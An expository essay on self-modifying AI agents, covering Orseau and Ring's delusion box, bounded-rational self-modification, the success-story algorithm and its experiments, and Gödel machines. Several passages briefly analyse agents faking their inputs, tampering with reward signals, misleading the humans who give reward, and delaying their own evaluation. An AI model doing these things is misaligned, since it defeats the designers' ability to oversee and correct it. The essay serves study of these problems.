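In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) compared several kinds of agents that can modify their own code. They based the agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that learns to act well in any computable environment. One seeks reward, one tries to reach a goal, one tries to predict what it will observe, and one seeks knowledge. In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave the agents a "delusion box" that lets them alter their own inputs as they like.

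The box undermines the utility functions of three of the agents, and *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* reports that only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as expected. This is probably because an agent can supply itself with rewards or easily predicted inputs, but it learns nothing about the world from inputs it has made up. So some definitions of "useful" are harder to satisfy with fake inputs than others. That helps only designers who want knowledge for its own sake, and most want a system that uses knowledge for some other purpose.

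### Agents that choose slightly wrong

Real systems don't choose perfectly, and the reassuring theorem fails for agents that fall even slightly short. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent whose first choice has an expected value within $\varepsilon$ of the best available. They proved that its expected loss at step $t$, compared with keeping its original policy, can be as large as about

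$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

This follows from discounting, since a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ when valued from the first step. An agent that tolerates errors of size $\varepsilon$ will therefore tolerate any later loss for which $\gamma^{t-1}\delta \le \varepsilon$, and dividing by $\gamma^{t-1}$ gives the bound. The second term applies because the agent cannot lose more than all the utility available to it.

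With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the possible loss starts at 0.01 out of a maximum of 10. It reaches 0.1 by step 23, 1 by step 45, and the full 10 by step 67. The possible loss grows more slowly for an agent that discounts less heavily. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same $\varepsilon$, total loss becomes possible only after about 900 steps.

Other kinds of error don't grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues also considered agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, or a discount factor that is too low. These agents lose no more than they would without the ability to self-modify, because they apply their nearly correct standards perfectly and reject any change that looks worse by those standards. If each step's utility is off by at most 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent can lose up to 0.2 out of 10, and this limit is the same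 at every step.

These are worst cases. Some agents could do nearly as badly as the bound allows, but Tětek and colleagues don't claim that most would. They also assume that the agent can change itself in any way and that nobody corrects it. If the designers care less about the distant future in exactly the proportion that $\gamma$ gives, the later losses hardly matter to them. The result is worrying if they introduced discounting only to make the calculations manageable, as often happens.

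Even so, I think the result matters more for recursive self-improvement than the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. An agent that already chooses perfectly has little need to improve itself. Agents that could gain a lot from better decision-making must be choosing imperfectly now, so they can't rely on their own judgement by the old standard to keep their later versions from going wrong.

### Would a formal measure of intelligence help?

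One might hope to settle what "useful" means by measuring intelligence itself. The best-known proposal is the universal intelligence measure of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It scores an agent's policy $\pi$ by its performance in every computable environment $\mu$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, scaled between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $\mu$, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

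The formula breaks the circle in which "useful" means "better at improving", because it defines a better agent without reference to improvement. It relies instead on a choice of how to weight tasks, which is less arbitrary than a hand-built benchmark because the same rule covers every environment. But the rule uses program length, which depends on the programming language, and a difference of a few bits can change which agent is rated better.

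Suppose a modification raises performance in one environment by 0.2 and lowers it in another by 0.3. If the first environment takes 10 bits to describe and the second takes 12, the first has four times the weight. In units of the smaller weight, the change gains 0.8 and loses 0.3, so it counts as an improvement. In a language where the two lengths are swapped, it gains 0.2 and loses 1.2, so it no longer does. The lengths in any two general-purpose languages can differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number may be large.

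Nobody can compute this measure exactly, because no program can find $K(\mu)$ for every environment. In practice, a tester would have to pick a finite sample of environments, which is again a set of tasks. The measure also doesn't account for how long the agent takes to think. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) address this with a measure for agents that have limited time and memory and are computed by their environment, which can also modify them. Such agents are much closer to a real self-modifying program, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each possible environment.

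Jürgen Schmidhuber's appeal to general problem-solving capacity runs into the same difficulty whenever a change helps with some problems and hurts with others. A system could avoid weights by accepting a change only if the system still solves every problem it solved before and at least one more. This rule is safe but very strict, because it would reject any change that involves a trade-off, including one like change B that makes the system slightly worse now and better later. And no one could check the rule over an unlimited range of problems.

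Nothing in these measures prevents a system from modifying them. A system that could edit the list of environments, or the rewards they return, could raise its measured intelligence as easily as H59 raised its Worth.

The universal measure also gives little weight to the ability an intelligence explosion depends on. An environment that rewards an agent for designing better AI systems probably takes a long program to describe, and every ten extra bits divide its weight by about a thousand. A change that made a system much better at designing its successor but slightly worse at very simple games could therefore lower the system's score.

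## Keeping changes that are followed by faster reward

A designer who can't say in advance what makes a change useful can still judge it by what happens afterward. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) describes a system that receives reward from its environment and keeps a self-modification only as long as reward has come in faster since the modification than before it. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes and tests a general version of this method, the success-story algorithm.

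The algorithm looks for reward acceleration, meaning that the average reward per unit of time since a modification is higher than the average since earlier starting points. A useful modification is therefore one that brings more reward over the system's lifetime. The average since a change includes reward from later changes, so a change that brings no reward itself can still count as useful if it makes later changes better. Measuring usefulness this way avoids the circular definition because every comparison is based on reward, which the system doesn't define.

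### The stack, the tags and the undoing

The system runs only once, starting at time 0, and never restarts. Its policy is a table of probabilities, and some of its actions alter that table. Time spent learning counts as part of the run, so a change that takes a long time to compute has to speed up reward enough to make up for that time.

The algorithm keeps a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at the top. Just before an action alters part of the policy, the algorithm puts a copy of the old part on the stack. The stack also holds tags, which are pairs $(t, R(t))$ of the time of an evaluation and the total reward the system had received by then.

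An evaluation at time $t$ goes as follows:

1. If the stack has no tags, add the tag $(t, R(t))$ and finish.
2. Otherwise, find the top tag $(t', R(t'))$ and the next tag below it, $(t'', R(t''))$. If there is no tag below, use time 0 and reward 0.
3. Check whether average reward since the top tag is higher than average reward since the tag below:

$$\frac{R(t)-R(t')}{t-t'} > \frac{R(t)-R(t'')}{t-t''}.$$

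4. If it is, add the tag $(t, R(t))$ and finish.
5. If it isn't, restore every part of the policy saved since $t'$, remove those copies and the top tag, and go back to step 1.

Here is an example with invented numbers. By time 100 the system has earned 10 points. The stack is empty, so the algorithm adds the tag (100, 10), and the system makes change A. By time 200 it has earned 30 points. It has averaged 0.2 since A and 0.15 over its whole life, so A stays. The algorithm adds the tag (200, 30), and the system makes change B. By time 300 it has earned 45 points:

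| Starting point | Reward since then | Time since then | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change B, time 200 | 15 | 100 | 0.15 |
| Change A, time 100 | 35 | 200 | 0.175 |
| Start of life, time 0 | 45 | 300 | 0.15 |

The average since B doesn't exceed the average since A, so the algorithm undoes B. It then keeps A, because the average since A (0.175) is higher than the lifetime average (0.15). The system continues with the policy it had before B.

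Changes that the system makes between the same two evaluations share a tag, and the algorithm keeps or undoes them together. It can therefore keep a bad change because a good one was made at about the same time.

### What the criterion guarantees

Let $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_V$ be the times of the tags that survive an evaluation at time $t$, from oldest to newest. The algorithm ensures that

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \cdots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}.$$

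Schmidhuber and colleagues call this the success-story criterion. The average reward since each surviving tag is higher than the average since any earlier surviving tag.

Comparing only the top two tags in step 3 is enough to establish the whole chain. The average since A combines the period between A and B with the period since B, so B passes exactly when reward has come faster since B than between A and B. In the example, that means comparing 0.15 with 0.2. Each period between surviving tags therefore has a higher average than the one before it. If the newest period has the highest average, including it raises the average since every older tag, so the older tags pass too.

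This guarantee is about the past and holds in any environment. To apply it to the future, the system has to assume that changes that have survived so far will remain useful. Schmidhuber and colleagues state this assumption, and the system can correct it at each evaluation.

A system that never changes itself also meets the criterion, because its stack holds no modifications to test. Schmidhuber and colleagues therefore require that the environment allow some changes that speed up reward, and that no action's probability fall to zero. The system then "cannot help getting better", in the sense that it keeps trying and discarding changes until it finds some that last.

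They acknowledge that neither this algorithm nor any other can guarantee that reward will rise in every fixed period, or that the system will find the best policy. They add that nothing general can be said about the speed of improvement, which depends on the environment and the system's initial actions. This limits how much the criterion supports the argument for an intelligence explosion. A system whose average reward in successive periods was 0.1, 0.15, 0.175, 0.1875 and so on would satisfy the criterion forever without reaching 0.2.

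### The maze experiment

Schmidhuber and colleagues first tested the algorithm with a fixed learning rule, which makes it easier to see what selection adds. The rule extends Levin search, a method for finding a program that solves a given problem. It gives each candidate program running time in proportion to its probability, and doubles the overall budget until one of them works. In the adaptive version, each success raises the probabilities of the instructions in the successful program. With nine possible instructions, each starts with a probability of about 0.11, and a learning rate of 0.2 raises the successful one to 0.29. This speeds up the next search if the solution is similar, and slows it down otherwise.

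The problems were seven goals in a maze of 23 by 23 squares. The agent could sense only whether the way was clear ahead, to its left or to its right. The experiment lasted 40 epochs. The agent had to find the four easiest goals in each of the first ten epochs, and the researchers added a harder goal every ten epochs. Each goal brought a reward of 1 divided by the length of the path, and the steps of every failed program counted toward the total number of steps. The researchers reset the probabilities whenever they added a goal in one condition, but never reset them in the fully incremental condition.

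| | Adaptive search alone | With the success-story algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Total steps, no resets | 1,820,000 | 873,000 |
| Total steps, with resets | 1,670,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Steps in the last epoch of each goal set, no resets | 29,700 | 9,920 |
| Steps in the last epoch of each goal set, with resets | 6,910 | 6,230 |
| Modifications in force at the end, no resets | 996 | 63 |
| Modifications in force at the end, with resets | 377 | 61 |

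The most important result is that, with the algorithm, the system did better when it carried its experience over to new goals than when it started again, while without the algorithm it did worse. Selection therefore made old experience worth keeping, which is necessary for improvements to compound.

In one case, after the agent found goal 5, the learning rule made the instructions of its shortest solution much more likely. The solution to goal 6 was the same program except that its last instruction was a jump back to an earlier line. That instruction depended on three probability distributions, which the learning rule had just shifted in the wrong direction. The agent searched for a long time without reward, so its average reward fell, and the algorithm undid the recent changes before the agent had found goal 6. This made jumps more likely again and sped up the search.

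The algorithm also made the system less sensitive to its learning rate. The system found every goal in an acceptable time at all 95 rates tested, from 0.01 to 0.95, whereas only low rates worked without the algorithm or resets. The totals in the table use the best rate for each method, so they probably understate the algorithm's advantage for someone who doesn't know the best rate in advance.

The algorithm kept 63 modifications without resets and 61 with them. Schmidhuber and colleagues say these are about 6% and 16% of all modifications, but the totals (996 and 377) come from separate runs without the algorithm, so they aren't counts of the modifications it had to choose from. Most of the time saved came from learning rather than selection. Ordinary Levin search took 27.8 million steps to find all seven goals. The adaptive version without resets took 289,000 the first time it faced all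 seven, and selection reduced this to 230,000.

The last epochs also show that a change can survive after it has stopped helping. Once the system had practised a set of goals, it took 6,230 steps if it had started that set afresh, and 9,920 if it had kept its changes from earlier goals. Schmidhuber and colleagues attribute the difference to "evolutionary ballast" from earlier solutions. The older changes had helped the system reach new goals sooner, but the algorithm didn't remove them when they began to slow it down.

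### When the learning strategy can change too

In the maze, the system could change its probabilities but not the rule that changed them. The second implementation removes this restriction. Its policy is a row of program cells, each with its own probabilities for what it will contain. The system draws instructions from these cells and executes them. Most instructions do arithmetic or act on the environment, but one raises a chosen probability in a chosen cell by 15%. Because the policy determines how often the system uses this instruction and on which cells, each change to the policy can affect how the system makes later changes.

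Schmidhuber had tested an early version in 1994. Every 1,000 steps, the system received a point for each of 30 variables that contained the variable's own address, and all the variables were then reset to zero. With self-modification off, the system averaged 1.4 points over a billion steps, and one of those points came automatically. With self-modification on, it was averaging about 23.7 points by the end. In a small navigation task, the average trip to the goal took 12,637 steps without self-modification and about 80 by the end of the run with it.

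The differences are large, but the comparison does not separate the effect of self-modification from the effect of choosing which changes to keep. The system without self-modification could not learn at all, so its results do not show how a system would do if it modified itself and kept every change. Schmidhuber presented the tests as illustrations and did not claim statistical significance.

Schmidhuber and colleagues later gave the system a series of functions to compute, from $x+y$ to $(x+y-z)^8$. The tasks became harder as its reward increased. After about 100 million trials, it could compute the last function almost perfectly. They estimate that random search would need about $10^{17}$ trials, but that is for finding the hardest function without training on the easier ones first, so the speed-up comes from the training sequence as well as the selection.

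These experiments give a better idea of how strict the algorithm is, because each one's counts come from a single run. In 1994 the system made about 45,800 changes in its first two million steps, and 49 entries remained on the stack. In the function experiment, about 200 of roughly 500,000 changes were still in force at the end, or one in 2,500. Such a low rate would make sense if good proposals were very rare, but it doesn't show that the algorithm kept the right ones.

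The system modified its own way of learning. Some of the surviving changes in 1994 altered the probability of the instruction that makes changes. In the function experiment, the system greatly increased its use of this instruction early on and reduced it when there was little left to learn. This meets the test for recursive self-improvement if those changes helped the system find better ones later. Schmidhuber and colleagues say it is quite difficult to find out how much they helped.

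They also describe a harder task, in which two agents had to find keys and open doors for each other in an environment of 600 by 500 pixels. Averaged over four simulations, the agents became 60 times faster at reaching the goal. Several standard learning methods had failed at this task.

### One life and no comparison run

The algorithm compares reward before and after a change, but a change is useful if reward is higher than it would have been without it. The two comparisons can give different results for several reasons, and the system runs only once, so it cannot repeat the same period without the change.

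A useless or harmful change can pass the test by chance. If reward varies randomly, a change that does nothing has about an even chance of passing a single comparison between two periods of equal length. Longer testing doesn't always correct the mistake. Suppose a system normally earns 0.2 points per step, has an unlucky period at 0.15, and then makes a change that lowers its normal rate to 0.18. With more testing, the average since the change will settle near 0.18, which is still above 0.15, so the algorithm will keep the harmful change.

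Schmidhuber accepts that the system never has proof that a change caused higher reward, and that an apparent success may be a fluke. He argues that a system without complete knowledge of its environment can rely only on experience. He adds that a useless change typically survives because useful changes made later compensate for it, and that the system can still correct it with further changes.

That explanation makes the damage less serious, but it also shows a weakness in how the algorithm gives credit. Everything earned after a change counts in its favour, so one big improvement can keep all the changes beneath it on the stack from being undone. In the 1994 experiments, the algorithm hardly ever undid changes older than those from the ten most recent useful self-modification programs. Schmidhuber takes this to mean that old changes are safe, but the results would look much the same if some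 of those changes were useless and later successes kept them in place.

The algorithm can also make mistakes when the environment changes. If reward becomes twice as easy to get just after a useless change, the algorithm keeps the change. If reward becomes half as easy to get just after a change that improves performance by 50%, the average falls by a quarter, and the algorithm undoes a good change. Schmidhuber replies that the system cannot determine whether reward changed because of outside events or because of its own earlier actions. That is true of a system that runs only once and never meets the same situation twice. A designer who can copy the program can avoid the problem by running it with and without the change on the same tasks.

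When reward drops sharply, the algorithm undoes changes in reverse order. Suppose the system earns 0.1 per step until it makes change A at time 100, then 0.2 until it makes change B at time 200, and 0.4 after that. At time 400 the task changes and reward stops. By time 600 the average reward per step since B has fallen to 0.2, and the algorithm undoes B. If there is still no reward at time 1,100, it undoes A too. Schmidhuber considers this reasonable, because the undoing should stop when the remaining policy suits both the old task and the new one.

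The software project cybertronai rebuilt the maze experiment in miniature as *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, part of its catalogue *Schmidhuber Problems* (2026). The strict criterion tended to clear the entire stack whenever the task changed, so the programmers gave each modification at least 200 steps before its first test. With this rule, the system's success rate late in each task averaged 83% over ten runs, compared with 70% when it kept every change. A system that started afresh on each task reached 100%. This is weak evidence about the original experiment, because the maze was tiny, the learning rule was different and nobody has peer-reviewed the work. But it suggests that carrying changes over is worthwhile only when relearning is slow, as it was in the larger maze.

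### Harm, timing and the source of reward

The algorithm can reject a harmful change only after the system has tried it. In the last example, suppose that B caused the reward to stop at time 400. The system would go without reward for 200 steps before the algorithm undid B, because B had earned a high reward until then. If B had earned 0.4 for 10,000 steps instead of 200, the system could go another 10,000 steps without reward before B failed the test.

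Undoing a change restores the old policy but doesn't reverse the change's effects on the environment. Schmidhuber acknowledges this and hopes that the system will learn strategies for reversing some of the indirect effects. If a change leads a robot to break its arm, restoring the old policy won't mend the arm. The old policy may also earn less reward than it used to, since it relied on having two arms. Average reward would then stay low, and the algorithm might undo earlier changes that had nothing to do with the accident.

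The result of a comparison can also depend on when it is made. In the first example, the algorithm undid B at time 300. If it had waited until time 310 and the system had just received 10 points, the average since B would have been 0.227 and the average since A 0.214, so the algorithm would have kept B.

In the self-modifying versions, the system has some control over when evaluation happens. An instruction ends each series of self-modifications, and in the 1994 version no evaluation can take place until the system executes it. Schmidhuber's reasons are that reward may arrive long after the change that earned it, and that two changes may work well together even though each would do harm alone. Time still counts against the system while it delays evaluation, and the delay can't be expected to last forever because the instruction's probability never reaches zero. Schmidhuber (2011) says in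 *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* that the system even learns to extend its evaluations until its reward statistics are reliable.

The system benefits from learning this only if reliable evaluations lead to more reward over its life. A series of changes that postpones its own evaluation also stays in force longer, whether or not it is useful. In the 1997 version, evaluation waits until the system has received a certain number of rewards after it finishes modifying itself. A change that stopped all reward would therefore delay its own evaluation until an action happened to earn a reward. The 1994 version avoids this particular problem because it makes the comparison after every instruction when no series of changes is under way.

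Finally, the algorithm takes reward as given. The code that compares averages and restores old policies is outside the system's control, much like the code that Lenat protected in Eurisko, but the system's actions can affect the reward that this code receives. A change that led the system to tamper with its reward signal, or to mislead a person who gives reward, would look like an excellent improvement. Schmidhuber reasonably treats a teacher as part of the learning algorithm's environment, but this means the algorithm cannot distinguish pleasing the teacher from doing what the teacher wants.

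### Later uses

In 2011 Schmidhuber described the method as "waiting to be re-discovered". One later study, *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019), combined it with a neural network that learned to navigate mazes. A self-modifying policy decided when to train the network and when to use its output, and the success-story algorithm decided which changes to keep. On ten difficult mazes, the network alone learned a nearly optimal route in four but often got stuck in the others. The combined system did as well on those four and rarely got stuck in the rest, because it ignored the network's output in corridors where that output was poor. All the self-modifying systems in the study used the success-story algorithm, so the results don't show how much the selection contributed. The study also didn't count computation time, which removes the original requirement that learning make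 up for the time it takes.

Saving the old version and returning to it has lasted better than the criterion of faster reward. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* lists rollback among the things self-modifying agents need, along with tests on tasks held back from the improvement process. Schmidhuber later proposed a stricter rule in *Goedel Machines*, under which a system changes itself only after proving that the change will bring more utility than continuing to search for a better one.

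## Keeping only changes proved useful

The success-story algorithm rejects a harmful change only after the system has run with it for a while. A system could avoid that damage by establishing beforehand whether a change is useful. No procedure can do this for every possible change, but a system can accept only the changes it has proved useful. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) set out the best-known design of this kind, which he named after the logician Kurt Gödel.

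### Why no procedure can judge every change

No procedure can correctly judge whether each proposed change is useful. A proposed program might start by searching for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it goes on to do its job much better than the present program. If there is none, it searches forever and never does its job. So the change is useful only if Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that there is no such number, is false. A programmer could replace this search with any other computation, and the change would then be useful only if that computation ended. A procedure that judged every change correctly could therefore tell whether any given computation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

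Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this result to every property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns a program's behaviour rather than its text. Doing better than the present program is such a property, as long as some program does better.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows how to construct, for any given test, a program that the test misjudges. In its model, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The present program outputs 0. The test compares it with a candidate and always either accepts or rejects the candidate. The candidate runs its own copy of the test on itself. If the test accepts it, the candidate outputs 0 and is no improvement. If the test rejects it, the candidate outputs 1 and would have been an improvement.

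Adding randomness to the test doesn't help. If a randomized test were wrong at most a third of the time on every pair of programs, an ordinary program could try all the possible coin flips and give the majority answer, which would always be right. It also doesn't help to ask only for a procedure that finds one improvement whenever a source of proposals contains one.

These results are worst-case, and Moser and colleagues stress that the results don't rule out good tests for restricted kinds of change. A time limit also removes the difficulty. If a program's score depends only on its first million steps, a test can run it for a million steps and check the score. The contrary candidate then scores 0, because it can't finish running its copy of the test within the limit. But passing the test doesn't guarantee anything about what a program does after that limit.

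### Proof as an acceptance rule

Another option is to keep the unlimited notion of usefulness but not try to judge every change. A formal proof is a list of statements, each either an axiom (a statement taken as given) or derived from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A simple program can check the list line by line and will always finish, however hard the proof was to find. A filter that accepts only changes that come with a proof of usefulness has a false acceptance rate of zero, provided the axioms are true. In the earlier worked example, such a filter could never make the system worse, however rare good proposals were.

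However, the filter rejects every good change that lacks a proof, and Moser and colleagues show that there are infinitely many of these. A computer can list all the provable improvements by going through every possible proof in order, but in their model no computer can list all the real ones. Confirming an improvement requires knowing that the old program scores 0, and some programs score 0 because they run forever, which no finite run can confirm. So some real improvements are missing from the list of provable ones. The number missing can't be finite, because a programmer could then add them by hand and complete the list.

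This result does not show what share of a competent designer's good ideas would be unprovable. It could be a tiny fraction or nearly all of them.

### The parts of a Gödel machine

The machine has a single life of $T$ steps. At each moment its goal is to maximize utility, which is normally the total reward it can expect from then on:

$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{time}}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s, Env\right].$$

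Here $s$ is the content of the machine's storage, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $\mu$ is the probability distribution that governs how the environment responds.

The initial software consists of two programs that share the computer's time. One is a problem solver, which acts on the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for a new program, called *switchprog*, together with a proof that switching to it is useful. The proofs start from axioms that describe:

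- the hardware, for example that the counter for the next instruction goes up by one unless there is a jump
- costs and rewards, for example that total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1
- the environment, as far as the designers know how it behaves
- the initial software, including the proof searcher itself
- the utility function

There are also standard axioms for arithmetic and probability. Software can contain a complete description of itself, as shown by programs that print their own text.

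The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, because a short program can write a long proof. A proof technique can change the proof only through a few fixed instructions. One adds an axiom and another applies a rule of inference. A third turns the current contents of part of the storage into a theorem, so that the machine can use what it has observed. None of the instructions can add an invalid line, so the proof is correct at every stage.

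The instruction *check()* tests whether the last line of the proof is the target theorem, the statement the machine needs. This theorem refers to a particular future step $t_1$, since checking and switching take time. If the line matches and enough time is left, *check()* changes the variable *switchbit* from 0 to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed, and hands control to *switchprog*. The new program can then rewrite everything except a few hardware items, such as the clock and the inputs.

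### The target theorem and global optimality

The target theorem is

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)\big] > u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)\big].$$

The expression $s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}(t_1)=1)$ means the machine's storage at step $t_1$ with the switchbit set to 1 and everything else unchanged. In words, the machine can expect more utility if it switches to the new program at $t_1$ than if it doesn't.

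If it doesn't switch, it keeps running its current software, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side therefore accounts for every rewrite the searcher might still find, and for the time it would take to find it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine would earn 100 points over the rest of its life if it never changed. A rewrite would raise the total to 120 but delete the proof searcher. If the machine waited, the searcher would later find a better rewrite, and the total would be 140. The target theorem is false for the first rewrite, because 120 is less than 140, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. Now suppose the first rewrite made the same improvement but kept the searcher. The machine would benefit immediately and still find the better rewrite later, for a total of perhaps 150. The theorem would then be true, and the machine would switch if it found a proof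 in time.

A system that takes the first improvement it finds may lose the chance of a larger one. The target theorem rules this out, so Schmidhuber calls every accepted rewrite globally optimal.

The rewrite is optimal only compared with waiting for the present proof searcher to find something else, and only relative to the utility function, the axioms and the machine's resources. If the searcher would never find anything better, a rewrite that raises expected utility from 100 to 101 counts as globally optimal, even if a program with an expected utility of 1,000 exists. Because utility is an expected value, a provably worthwhile change can still turn out badly.

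The comparison also includes any changes the new program would later make to itself. A Gödel machine could therefore accept, without a trial period, a change that lowers reward at first but makes later improvements easier, if it could prove that it would run long enough for the later gains to outweigh the initial loss. Schmidhuber argues that one such proof covers improving, improving at improving, and all further levels at once. Such a proof is difficult because it has to account for the behaviour of programs that don't exist yet. A separate problem is whether a system can rely on its successor's proofs.

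### Rewriting the searcher and the goal

The machine can rewrite its own proof searcher. To prove that a rewrite is worthwhile, it only has to show which side of the target theorem is larger, without calculating either side. For example, if a rewrite takes little time and doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines, the benefit may be easy to prove without knowing the value of the rest of the machine's life. The machine could also add convenient theorems to its axioms, or spend 10 years of a 100-year life building itself faster hardware.

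In some environments the best strategy is to repeat one simple action forever, as fast as possible. Schmidhuber points out that the machine might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. So a provably useful change can make a system less intelligent, and an endless series of such changes would not necessarily produce an intelligence explosion.

The machine can also replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the present one. This is Schmidhuber's answer to the worry that the machine might adopt a bogus function with enormous rewards, since those rewards count for nothing under the present function. The realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues described follows the same rule and has the same weakness, which is that it will also keep a goal that its designers got wrong.

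The designers have to supply the first utility function, and no proof establishes whether it expresses what they want. If utility is total reward, a plan to seize control of the reward signal could be provably useful. The new program can't write directly to the storage that holds the inputs, but the machine could still interfere with whatever sends them.

### The cost of finding a proof

Checking a proof is quick, but finding one may take longer than the machine's lifetime. The initial searcher applies a version of Levin search, the method from the maze experiment, to proof techniques. With $K$ possible instructions, a technique $w$ of length $l(w)$ has probability $P(w) = K^{-l(w)}$, which determines its share of the search time. Schmidhuber proves that if this technique would find a proof in $f$ steps, the searcher needs at most a fixed multiple of $f/P(w)$ steps.

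This search is optimal up to a constant factor, because $1/P(w)$ doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, but that factor can be enormous. With 10 equally likely instructions, a technique of 20 instructions has a probability of $10^{-20}$. If that technique could find the proof in one second when run by itself, the searcher might need about $10^{20}$ seconds, or three trillion years.

Schmidhuber replies that the machine can reduce the delay by rewriting its searcher. It can also reuse earlier successes by spending half its time on proof techniques that begin with the most recent one that worked. Both methods help only after the slow initial searcher has found its first proof. Designers could shorten that first search by adding useful theorems to the axioms from the start, though he leaves open which ones to add. He answers the objection that automated theorem proving is very hard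 by saying that important proofs have already depended on computers, and that humans face the same fundamental limits.

He also suggests starting the machine with a strong problem solver, such as HSEARCH, which Marcus Hutter designed for precisely specified problems. HSEARCH searches proofs for programs that provably solve the problem within a known time, and meanwhile runs the one with the best time bound so far. It is almost as fast as the fastest program that provably solves the problem, apart from a fixed delay that may be enormous. Hutter's related method, AIXI(*t*,*l*), is for tasks with rewards. The Gödel machine would replace either method as soon as it found a provably better strategy.

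This gives the machine a starting point that is good in theory but impractically slow. Before AIXI(*t*,*l*) takes its first action, it examines every proof up to some length $L$, in time proportional to $L \cdot 2^L$, which is about $10^{32}$ for $L = 100$. Schmidhuber gives an example in which the machine could escape this delay. Suppose that pressing a lever repeatedly earns the maximum reward, and that the axioms make this easy to prove. The machine could quickly prove that it should abandon the preparations and press the lever. The example shows that provable improvements exist, but only for a world so simple that the machine's designers could almost have written the best program themselves.

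### Useful changes that have no proof

Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Even with unlimited time, a Gödel machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove useful. Schmidhuber (2009) accepts in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* that even this ideal machine has "limits of the Gödelian kind". A real one would also have to ignore improvements it couldn't prove useful soon enough.

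He thinks these limits should not worry anyone, because if a rewrite has no proof of usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". This is a fair claim about what humans can prove, but people also adopt changes that they can't prove useful. The coding agent that Robeyns and colleagues built got much better at repairing software without a proof for any of its changes. A Gödel machine would not have made those changes until it had proved them useful.

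Schmidhuber's better argument is that Rice's theorem concerns behaviour over an infinite range of inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life deals with a limited number of events. This makes the usefulness of a change decidable in principle, at least if the axioms let the machine calculate expected reward, but the calculation might take longer than the machine's life.

### Axioms for a world nobody can fully describe

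The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they don't lead to a contradiction, but the guarantee also needs them to be true. If an axiom gives a robot's battery life as ten hours when it is two, the robot could validly prove that a long journey is worth making, then run out of power on the way. The success-story algorithm would at least undo a change that stopped bringing reward. A Gödel machine would need another proof before it changed back, built from the same axioms or from what it had observed since.

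Schmidhuber replies that axioms can express uncertainty by specifying which probability distributions are possible for the environment, rather than exactly what it will do. The proofs then concern expected reward. He applies the same idea to the hardware, which can also fail, so even a theorem is true only with some probability.

This makes false axioms easier to avoid but proofs harder to find. An axiom that allows any computable environment is fairly safe, but it includes environments in which a given change leads to disaster, so it gives little help in proving that the change is worthwhile. More detailed axioms support more proofs but are more likely to be wrong somewhere.

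Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from the opposite assumption, that nobody can fully describe a rich environment in advance. It is too complex and keeps changing, sometimes into states that neither the system nor its designers have seen. A physical system also has limited time, memory and computing power. They conclude that one can expect such a system to do its best, but not to behave optimally.

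Their own design, AERA, grows from a small initial program. It builds models of its environment and of itself as it gains experience, and discards components that perform poorly. They report that a prototype learned by watching how to take part in real-time dialogue with people. Unlike a Gödel machine, AERA cannot rewrite the part that manages its motivations, because doing so might let it escape the constraints its designers imposed.

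Schmidhuber himself co-authored the paper that raised this objection. The objection concerns whether anyone could write suitable axioms for the environments where self-improvement would matter most. It does not refute the optimality theorem, which is explicitly relative to the machine's axioms and resources.

### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, worked with Schmidhuber on an implementation. Steunebrink described its state to Muehlhauser (2013) in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. The design had a solver, a searcher, and a scheduler that divided time between the other two. The searcher could modify all three.

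To run it, Steunebrink built Sleight, a programming system in which a running program can inspect and change its own code, its variables and its list of unfinished function calls. Sleight divides a program's operation into tiny blocks and allows an inspection between any two of them, about 50 million times a second on an ordinary desktop computer. A program can easily cripple itself with these changes, but it can't crash the underlying system.

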